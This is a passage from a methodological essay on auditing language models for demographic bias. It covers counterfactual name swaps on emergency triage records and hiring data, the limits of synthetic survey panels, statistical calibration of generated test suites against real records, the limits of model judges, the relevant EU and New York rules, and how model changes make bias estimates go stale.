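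The database removes patients' names to protect their privacy, so a program drew replacements from American public records, matching each patient's sex and recorded race. This keeps a generator's stereotypes out of the choice, but the names may not suit the patients in other ways. One of the paper's examples is a 59-year-old called Keisha, although that name became common only in the 1970s. Privacy rules will often cause this problem, because bias audits usually use names to signal a person's demographic group, and names are among the first things hospitals delete.

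Young and Matthews report the *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the two versions get different ratings. They also report how many flips made the woman's case less urgent for each one that did so to the man's. If the flip rate is f and this ratio is R, the net share of pairs that went against women is

f × (R − 1) / (R + 1).

If the ratio is 2, for example, two-thirds of the flips go against women and one-third go against men, so the net rate against women is a third of the flip rate. The last column of the table applies this formula to the published figures.

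| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate without name, age or sex | Ratio, women to men | Net share against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 points |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 points |

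Young and Matthews conclude that all five models are more sensitive to gender than random variation would explain, because every flip rate exceeds 5%. The third column casts doubt on this. With the name, age and sex removed, the two halves of a pair should be identical, so any remaining flips are noise. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron, the noise roughly equals or exceeds the original flip rate. Removing the age may itself make some cases harder to rate consistently, but the researchers measured random variation directly only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 repeated cases changed.

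The direction of the flips is better evidence than their number, because random flips should go both ways equally. DeepSeek's flips went against women about twice as often as against men, and the ratio fell to 1.00 when the identifying details were removed. So DeepSeek appears to be biased against women, in a net 4% or so of pairs rather than the full 12%. Nemotron's 43.8% mostly shows that it gives unstable ratings. Using real patients didn't prevent this problem, and an audit with generated patients would need the same repeat test.

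Real records showed that the bias varied with age, which a generated set could easily have missed. For Gemini, the ratio was 0.91 among patients aged 18 to 44, so young men fared slightly worse than young women. It rose to 1.66 at ages 45 to 64 and 2.13 from 65 upwards. A suite with no patients over 47, like the one GPT-3.5 wrote for Veenhuizen and O'Malley, could have found a small bias against men. The bias also varied by complaint. In chest pain cases, DeepSeek rated the woman's case as less urgent 91 times and the man's 10 times.

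The sample still differs from the hospital's usual mix of patients. To have enough cases at every level, the researchers balanced them by urgency, so 16.8% were in the most urgent category, compared with 5.9% of eligible visits. The descriptions also leave out much that a nurse would notice, such as how the patient looks or whether they can walk. Young and Matthews state that they tested ratings of written summaries, not triage itself.

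Audits on real records can also disagree with each other. Young and Matthews compare their results with an earlier study of more than 150,000 admissions in Bordeaux, in which a model gave the female version of a record a less urgent rating about 2.1% more often than the male version. They describe their own ratios as substantially larger, but a ratio of 2.15 and a difference of 2.1% are not on the same scale. If the Bordeaux figure is in percentage points, it falls within the table's range of net shares, −1.8 to 4.4. Some disagreement is expected because the two studies used different models, countries and patients. If results from a synthetic suite differ by a point or two from those on one hospital's records, they may be no further off than results from another hospital's records would be.

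### Survey panels that match the average

Market researchers have a related problem with synthetic survey panels, in which a language model answers questions as if it were many different people. These panels show whether a model can reproduce real differences between groups, which a generator for a bias audit must also do if the auditor wants a realistic mix of cases.

Researchers usually check a panel's overall answers first, but this check can miss errors in the differences between groups. If two groups each make up half the population, and 60% of one and 40% of the other agree with a statement, overall agreement is 50%. A panel would match that figure exactly even if it showed 50% agreement in both groups or swapped the two groups' percentages.

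Both kinds of error occur in practice. The user research firm Nielsen Norman Group asked 604 professionals and 120 synthetic respondents the same question about terminology, according to Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), an AI-written news article. Terms from user experience design (UX) were the most common answer in both groups.

| Share using UX terms | Real people | Synthetic respondents |
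|---|---|---|
| Everyone | about 70% | 84% |
| Product managers | 44% | 93% |
| Product managers compared with everyone | 26 points lower | 9 points higher |

The article describes this as a difference between roles that shrank, but the difference changed direction when compared with the overall figure. The study's sample skewed towards people who already knew the field, so the human figures are not a perfect standard either.

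Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found instead that models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large. The researchers had four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer questions from the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. The models picked the wrong group as the most favourable in half of the American cases and most of the international ones. In up to 41% of the questions about values, they produced a split that did not exist among real people. For example, the share of real Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in banks varied only from 13% to 24% across political groups.

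One panel reversed a difference and the other magnified differences, so an auditor cannot assume that generated groups are always too similar or always too stereotyped. Models may exaggerate traits that people often discuss as part of someone's identity, such as politics, and underrepresent traits that people discuss less, such as job title. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

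Earlier results are similar. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) lists a 2023 study in which synthetic and real answers correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 overall, but at about 0.02 for political independents in 2020. It also lists a study in which a synthetic panel's average error for subgroups was above 10 points. That panel came within about 4 points on a question that pollsters ask often, but missed by 10 to 18 points on new questions about immigration. This difference matters for audits because a model may have seen the answers to familiar questions in training, and a good match on a well-known survey would then not carry over to a new one.

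Some synthetic panels reproduce group differences. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) reviews 19 studies and finds that accuracy varies by group, country and topic. Some models matched both the overall and the subgroup patterns in a European survey, though they predicted individuals poorly. In another reviewed study, the averages were fairly close, but 48% of the regression coefficients differed significantly from those in human data. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that the same model can appear suitable or unsuitable depending on which benchmark a researcher picks. For a bias audit, the relevant benchmark is the difference between groups.

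### Real records can mislead too

Real records are a poor standard if the auditor averages over situations in which the target model behaves differently. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows this with about 4.2 million job applications from 2018 to 2022, though the system it studied was not a language model. That system, made by the company pymetrics, scored applicants on how they played online games and recommended whether employers should consider them.

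American regulators often use the *four-fifths rule*. They divide a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, and look more closely if this *impact ratio* is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. Across all applications, the system recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, so the system passes, as it did in an earlier analysis by the company's researchers.

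Bommasani and colleagues then applied the rule to each position separately. The system failed it for Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data, and for Asian applicants in 5.3%. These included some heavily used positions, which received 25.9% of all applications from Black candidates and 14.7% of those from Asian candidates. The figures are corrected for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions. Without that correction, the 10.6% for Black applicants would be 17.6%.

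In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana, one of the researchers, explained the difference with the example of a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. Such cancelling is possible, but dilution seems to explain more of the result, because only 0.5% of positions failed for white applicants. For example, across ten jobs with equal numbers of applicants, a model might select 60% of both groups in nine jobs, but 60% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants in the tenth. The overall rate for Black applicants would be 57%, giving an impact ratio of 0.95, which passes easily even though the ratio in the tenth job is 0.5.

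Real Black and white applicants may differ in their game results as well as their race, so a low impact ratio, unlike a difference within a counterfactual pair, doesn't prove that the system reacted to race. A name-swapping test could not have found the disparity, because the games contain no names. A synthetic audit that finds no response to names and a real audit that finds unequal outcomes can therefore both be correct. Bommasani and colleagues note that in the 83,000-application hiring experiment, 7% of positions discriminated against Black names. That is close to their own 10.6%, but the experiment compared matched applications, while their study compared the people who actually applied.

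To test whether a synthetic suite agrees with real records, an auditor should run the same counterfactual swap on both and compare the disparities for each job, or for each complaint in a hospital. This needs far more data than a single overall comparison. Even with millions of applications, Bommasani and colleagues could check only 772 of the 1,746 positions for bias against Black applicants, partly because most applicants had not stated their race.

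## Calibrating a synthetic suite against real records

An auditor who cannot run a whole audit on real records can often get a few hundred of them, or at least published statistics about the people they describe. *Calibration* means using this limited information to correct the result of a synthetic suite. The easiest methods need only a few official tables. Methods that use real cases take more work, but they also correct errors that no table would reveal.

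### Names, ages and case mix from official statistics

A program can draw each person's age, sex, first name and type of case at random from published tables, and the generator then writes a case around those details. This prevents the gaps that Veenhuizen and O'Malley found when they compared generated patients with the census, such as having no one aged 60 or over.

Auditors still often leave these choices to a model. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a study of how language models judge start-up founders, used 36 names written by GPT-4o so that they would reflect a language model's own associations between names, sex and origin. Nobody checked how people read the names. This does little harm in a study that compares the same names at different dates, but it would be a poor way to estimate the disparity among real founders. Elbouanani and colleagues chose their politicians by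 how often news articles mentioned them, but had GPT-5.1 list the 1,200 companies. They checked 200 of the companies by hand and found no errors. This shows that the model did not invent companies, but not that the list resembles the companies people ask about.

The tables used for calibration should describe the people whose cases the target model will handle. A hospital's yearly statistics are a better guide to its patients than the census, because older people visit hospitals more often. The auditor also needs figures for combinations of characteristics. If half the patients are women and half are over 50, a suite could match both figures even if all the women in it were under 50 and all the men were over 50.

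The share of job or loan applications that are borderline can change the measured disparity more than age or sex does, but no official table gives this share. The auditor has to estimate it from real applications.

### A classifier that separates real cases from generated ones

With a few hundred real records, an auditor can find out what makes the generated cases different:

1. Mix equal numbers of real and generated cases, and remove obvious differences in layout.
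2. Train a simple classifier on most of them to guess which are real.
3. Test it on the rest. Guessing at random would give an accuracy of 50%.
4. List the words and features that influenced its guesses most, change the generator's instructions, and repeat.

A classifier that counts words is more useful here than a more accurate one that uses sentence embeddings, because the auditor can see which words it relies on. The auditor might find that generated applicants never have a gap in their work history, or that each has exactly one weakness. Layout matters because a classifier relies on whatever most easily separates the generated texts from the real ones. In the 2022 safety questions, for example, it could have relied on the word "Answer:", which appeared only at the end of the human-written questions.

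With 200 test cases, random guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%, so a classifier accuracy of 55% is no evidence that the synthetic and real records differ. It doesn't prove that they are alike either, since a better classifier might still separate them. A high accuracy may be harmless if it comes from spelling mistakes that don't affect the target model's output.

To see whether the differences between generated and real records matter, the auditor can compare the disparity in the most realistic quarter of the generated cases with that in the least realistic quarter. If the disparity is 6 points in the most realistic quarter and 1 point in the least realistic, the suite probably understates the bias. If it is 3 points in both, the features that distinguish generated cases from real ones probably have little effect on this target model.

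### Reweighting the generated cases

If the generator writes some types of case too rarely, the auditor can give those cases more weight:

weight = share of this type among real cases / share among generated cases.

Take the earlier example in which 40% of real cases are borderline but only 5% of the generated ones are.

| | Borderline cases | Clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real cases | 40% | 60% |
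| Share of generated cases | 5% | 95% |
| Weight | 8 | 0.63 |
| Disparity | 10 points | 0 points |

The weighted average is 0.05 × 8 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.63 × 0 = 4 points, which is the true figure. The unweighted average was 0.5 points.

When cases differ in too many ways to sort into types, the auditor can use the classifier to weight the generated cases. If the auditor trained it on equal numbers of real and generated cases, a generated case with a probability c of being real gets a weight of c / (1 − c). A probability of 80% gives a weight of 4, and 20% gives 0.25. This works only if the probabilities are accurate.

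Reweighting makes the result less precise, because a few cases now count for a lot. The effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For 10,000 generated cases with the weights in the table, this comes to about 2,800. The loss is much worse if a classifier can identify nearly every generated case, because almost all the weights are then close to zero and the result depends on the few cases it mistakes for real records.

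Reweighting cannot correct for cases that the generator never wrote. Suppose a quarter of real patients are over 60 and the suite contains none. If the disparity is 12 points for them and 2 points for everyone else, the true average is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 2 = 4.5 points. The auditor would still measure 2 points on the reweighted suite, whatever the weights, and would have to generate the missing cases to correct the estimate.

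Reweighting also works only if generated and real cases of the same type produce the same disparity. It removes only the part of the gap between the reported and true figures that comes from the mix of cases. If the generator describes older applicants as slightly less qualified, or the judge scores answers wrongly, those errors remain.

### Changing only the marker in real records

An auditor with enough real records can avoid most of these problems by changing only the marker of group membership in each record. The facts, the wording and the mix of cases are then real. Young and Matthews did this with emergency patients' records, and Elbouanani and colleagues did it with natural sentences.

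Some records have no plausible counterpart. Young and Matthews left out pregnancy-related visits, and could not make pairs from another 22 of their 9,368 cases because the complaint was specific to one sex. This kind of audit cannot measure how a model treats such patients.

The marker may also be the only invented part of the record, as the first names were in Young and Matthews' study. They tested how much the names mattered by changing only the patient's stated sex. The ratio of flips against women to flips against men fell from 1.34 to 1.00 for Gemini 3 Flash, and from 2.15 to 1.57 for DeepSeek-V3.1. So DeepSeek still showed bias against women without the invented names, but Gemini did not. Anyone who adds a marker to real records should run this comparison, because the results may depend on the marker they chose.

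There are often too few real pairs for a precise answer. If the disparity has a standard deviation of 30 points from case to case, 400 real records give a standard error of 30 / √400 = 1.5 points, and a 95% interval that extends almost 3 points in each direction. A synthetic suite of 10,000 cases would have a standard error of 0.3 points, but its estimate may be centered on the wrong figure.

### Correcting a large suite with a small paired sample

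Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* that simply pooling real and generated cases often gives badly biased estimates. For example, if 400 real records show a disparity of 5 points and 10,000 generated cases show 2 points, the combined average is 2.1 points, because the generated cases far outnumber the real ones.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) offers a better method from statistics. It is designed for scientists who have a few measurements that are hard to obtain and many predictions from a machine-learning model, for example of the shapes of proteins. The method measures how far off the predictions are on average where both exist, and corrects the average of all the predictions by that amount. It gives valid confidence intervals however bad the predictions are. *Revisiting inference after prediction*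 (2023), a separate check, confirmed that the intervals contain the true value as often as they should, whereas those from an earlier method did so only under very strong assumptions.

For a bias audit, the method could work like this:

1. Draw n real records at random from the cases the target model will handle.
2. Reduce each record to a short outline, such as the job, the years of experience and the main weakness, and have the generator write a new case from it. This case is the record's *synthetic twin*.
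3. Have the generator write N more cases in the same way, from outlines drawn from the same real case mix.
4. Swap the marker in every case and measure the disparity.

The corrected figure is then

corrected disparity = average over the N synthetic cases + average of (real − twin) over the n pairs.

Suppose the average disparity is 2 points in the 10,000 synthetic cases, 5 points in the 400 real records and 2.4 points in the twins of those records. The corrected disparity is then 2 + (5 − 2.4) = 4.6 points.

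The correction works because the twins and the other synthetic cases have the same average, apart from chance, so their averages cancel out and leave an estimate of the average over real records. The synthetic cases only reduce the noise in that estimate. The auditor therefore doesn't need to know whether the twins are inaccurate because of stereotypes, tidy wording or missing details.

The method fails if the auditor makes the N cases differently from the twins. Suppose the generator wrote the 10,000 cases freely and they showed a disparity of 0.5 points. The corrected figure would be 0.5 + 2.6 = 3.1 points, which is wrong because the twins' errors differ from those in the larger suite. Angelopoulos and colleagues also assume that both samples come from one population, though they describe an extension for some situations where the populations differ.

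Step 3 requires outlines of thousands of real cases. An employer or hospital may be willing to release a table of these outlines even if it cannot release the full documents. Byun and colleagues had an easier version of this problem because they had plenty of real text and lacked only human labels. They generated each synthetic text from one real text, so the two resemble each other.

The correction also cannot fix mistakes that affect the real records. If the same faulty judge scores the real cases and the twins, its errors remain in the corrected figure, so the n real pairs need clean markers and scores that people have checked.

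### When the correction makes things worse

How much the synthetic cases help depends on the correlation ρ between the disparity on a real record and the disparity on its twin. With a standard deviation of σ for both, the standard error of the corrected figure is

√(σ² / N + 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n).

With N = 10,000, n = 400 and σ = 30, a correlation of 0.8 gives a standard error of √(0.09 + 0.9), or about 1.0, compared with 1.5 from real records alone. A correlation of 0.3 gives √(0.09 + 3.15) = 1.8, so the auditor would do better to ignore the synthetic suite. The break-even correlation in this example is 0.52.

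A weight λ prevents this loss:

corrected disparity = average over real records + λ × (average over N synthetic cases − average over twins).

With λ = 1 this is the original correction, and with λ = 0 it is the average over the real records alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best value, which for equal standard deviations is

λ = ρ / (1 + n / N).

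| Correlation between record and twin | Standard error, real records alone | With full correction (λ = 1) | Best λ | With best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.48 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.29 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.5 |

With the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than one from the real records alone. But the auditor has to estimate λ from the same pairs, which adds a little error in small samples. Byun and colleagues' method also estimates from the data how much to rely on the synthetic cases, and useless cases do no harm when the sample is large.

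The gains are smaller than the size of the synthetic suite suggests. With 10,000 generated cases and a correlation of 0.8, the 400 real records are worth about 1,040. At a correlation of 0.3, they are worth about 440, so the generated cases add only as much as about 40 more real records would.

Nobody seems to have published this correlation for a bias audit. Elbouanani and colleagues found high correlations, but they compared names after averaging over hundreds of sentences, while this method compares individual cases. Random variation in the target model's answers also lowers the correlation. If half the variation in disparity from case to case is random noise, even perfect twins cannot correlate with their records at more than 0.5. The auditor can reduce the noise by running each case several times and averaging the results.

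A paired sample of 400 can also estimate only one overall figure with useful precision. If the auditor wants a separate correction for each of five jobs, each job has 80 real records, and the standard error from those records alone rises to 3.4 points.

### How much human checking a model judge can save

The same mathematics applies when a judge scores many answers and people check a few. Dorner and colleagues asked how many human verdicts a judge can replace. The real sample becomes worth at most

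1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as much, where ρ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones. They prove that if the judge is right no more often than the model it is judging, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5. The factor is then at most 2. However many answers the judge scores, it can save no more than half the human work.

They tested this on MMLU, a widely used exam, and on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions where experts chose the better of two answers. The possible savings stayed below a factor of two, often well below it, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, raising the factor slightly above two for a model a little weaker than the judge, but not for a stronger one.

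The limit is mathematical, so it doesn't depend on these models, which are now old. It may be especially relevant to bias audits, in which the target model treats most pairs fairly. If the target model treats 95% of pairs fairly, a judge has to agree with people on more than 95% of pairs before it can save more than half the labels.

Chance agreement, which raised the figures in Anthropic's test of political bias, can make a useless judge look good. Suppose human raters find bias in 5% of the pairs, and the judge flags 5% at random. The two agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of pairs, but their correlation is zero, so the judge doesn't reduce the human rating needed. Auditors who report agreement with human raters should also report the correlation.

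Some evidence suggests that such corrections work on real text. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared prediction-powered inference with a related method, design-based supervised learning, on four sets of short English or German texts. On average, both came closer to the reference result than a small sample of expert labels did alone. Design-based supervised learning did better overall but was less consistent. The comparison treats the experts' labels as correct, which is a strong assumption for judgements about bias.

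### Limits on access to real records

The records an auditor can get have often lost details the audit needs. The hospital data that Young and Matthews used, for example, has no names and lists every patient over 89 as 91. An auditor may also be unable to send real records to a target model on another company's servers, because the patients or applicants never agreed to this.

Auditors can make counterfactual pairs from real records that lack data on race, because they assign the group in each version. But they need recorded race to work out how often each group has a given proxy, or to check whether the disparity is larger on the applications that Black candidates actually send.

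EU law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, health and religion, but not to data on sex or age. Article 4a of the EU's AI Act now covers the use of specially protected data to look for bias. The article is part of a package of amendments that was in force by 29 July 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Companies that develop high-risk AI systems, which include hiring software, may process this data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and when "strictly necessary". One condition, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, is that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the aim. Another is that technical measures limit the re-use of the data. A company has to meet all of the safeguards, according to DLA Piper, also a law firm.

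According to a Council of the EU document, the European Commission originally proposed that the rule cover developers and users of all AI systems and models. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the EU's data protection authorities listed the proposal among their main concerns in January 2026. The digital rights group EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) says that the final amendments weaken or complicate the safeguards for sensitive data. The same amendments postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028, so the rule is in force before most of the duties it supports.

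The condition on synthetic data makes calibration a legal matter as well as a statistical one. A company that wants to use records of applicants' ethnicity has to explain why a synthetic suite would not be enough. The most direct evidence would be a comparison with those records, which the company may not yet be allowed to use. It could start with checks that need no sensitive data, such as training the classifier on applications without an ethnicity field, or swapping names on real applications. If these checks show that the generated cases are unrealistic, the company has a reason to ask to use the ethnicity records.

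New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Under the city's rules, the auditor must normally use historical data from employers' use of the tool. The auditor may use test data only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit. The published summary must then explain why the auditor did not use historical data and how the test data was generated and obtained. The rules do not require anyone to compare the test data with real applications.

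The New York audits report impact ratios, which a freely generated set of applicants can distort. If the generator gives one group weaker careers, that group's impact ratio falls even when the tool is fair. If it gives all groups similar careers, the ratio misses any disadvantage that comes from real differences in experience. Putting every group's names on the same résumés avoids the false disparity, but then the ratio measures only how the tool responds to names.

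### Why a calibration expires

Calibration corrects the size of a disparity for one target model at one time. Facchini's study shows how long such an estimate can stay accurate. Facchini gave models from five companies start-up pitches and asked whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in name, sex and university. For each pitch, each model was tested on 216 founder profiles 25 times each, giving 5,400 answers. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in total.

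Facchini tested four models in the first round. A year later, developers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the service Facchini had used. Only GPT-4.1 could be retested under the same name with the same prompts. The table shows some of its results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison, GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
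|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university or not | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Woman or man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French or white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese or US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The changes over the year were statistically significant when taken together, but no single change was significant once Facchini allowed for the small number of names and the number of comparisons. There is therefore good evidence that something changed, but weaker evidence of what changed. The cause is unknown. OpenAI states in its documentation that changes to its infrastructure can alter a model's output a few times a year, but the documentation doesn't show that this happened here.

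Replacing a model can change the form of a bias as well as its size. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, funded them 33 points more often but gave only about €9,000 more. An auditor who had calibrated a test only for the amounts would have missed most of the new disparity. A calibration could also go out of date within five weeks, even when the model's name and settings stayed the same. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 between September and October 2026.

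The direction of this preference was much more stable. Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs of the main pitch. But the size of the preference also depended on the kind of business. Across the six kinds tested, it varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.7 within five of the six models, and for the sixth, GPT-5.6 Sol, it changed sign. A correction measured on one kind of case may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model.

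Reusing a correction from one model can make the next model's result less accurate. In the worked example, the disparity was 2.6 points higher on the real records than on their synthetic twins. Suppose the next model shows a disparity of 3 points on both. Adding the old 2.6-point correction to the synthetic result would give 5.6, almost twice the true figure.

Auditors may get little warning before a model changes, although a New York audit counts as evidence for up to a year. Facchini found that companies' stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from zero to six months, and that none of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, and Mistral gave three for one of its models, although both companies' stated notice period is six months. From 8 October 2026, Google sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash under the old name,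 and disclosed this in its changelog but not in the model's answers.

Facchini recommends recording the model version with every answer and repeating the audit when the model changes, not at fixed intervals. With a stored set of real records and twins, the auditor only has to run the same cases again. If the disparities on the 400 real records correlate at 0.8 between the old and the new model, the standard error of the change is 30 × √(2 × 0.2 / 400), or about 0.9 points, which is small enough to detect a shift of 3 points. Keeping the records is difficult because the privacy rules that allow an auditor to use sensitive data for one audit may limit its re-use for the next.
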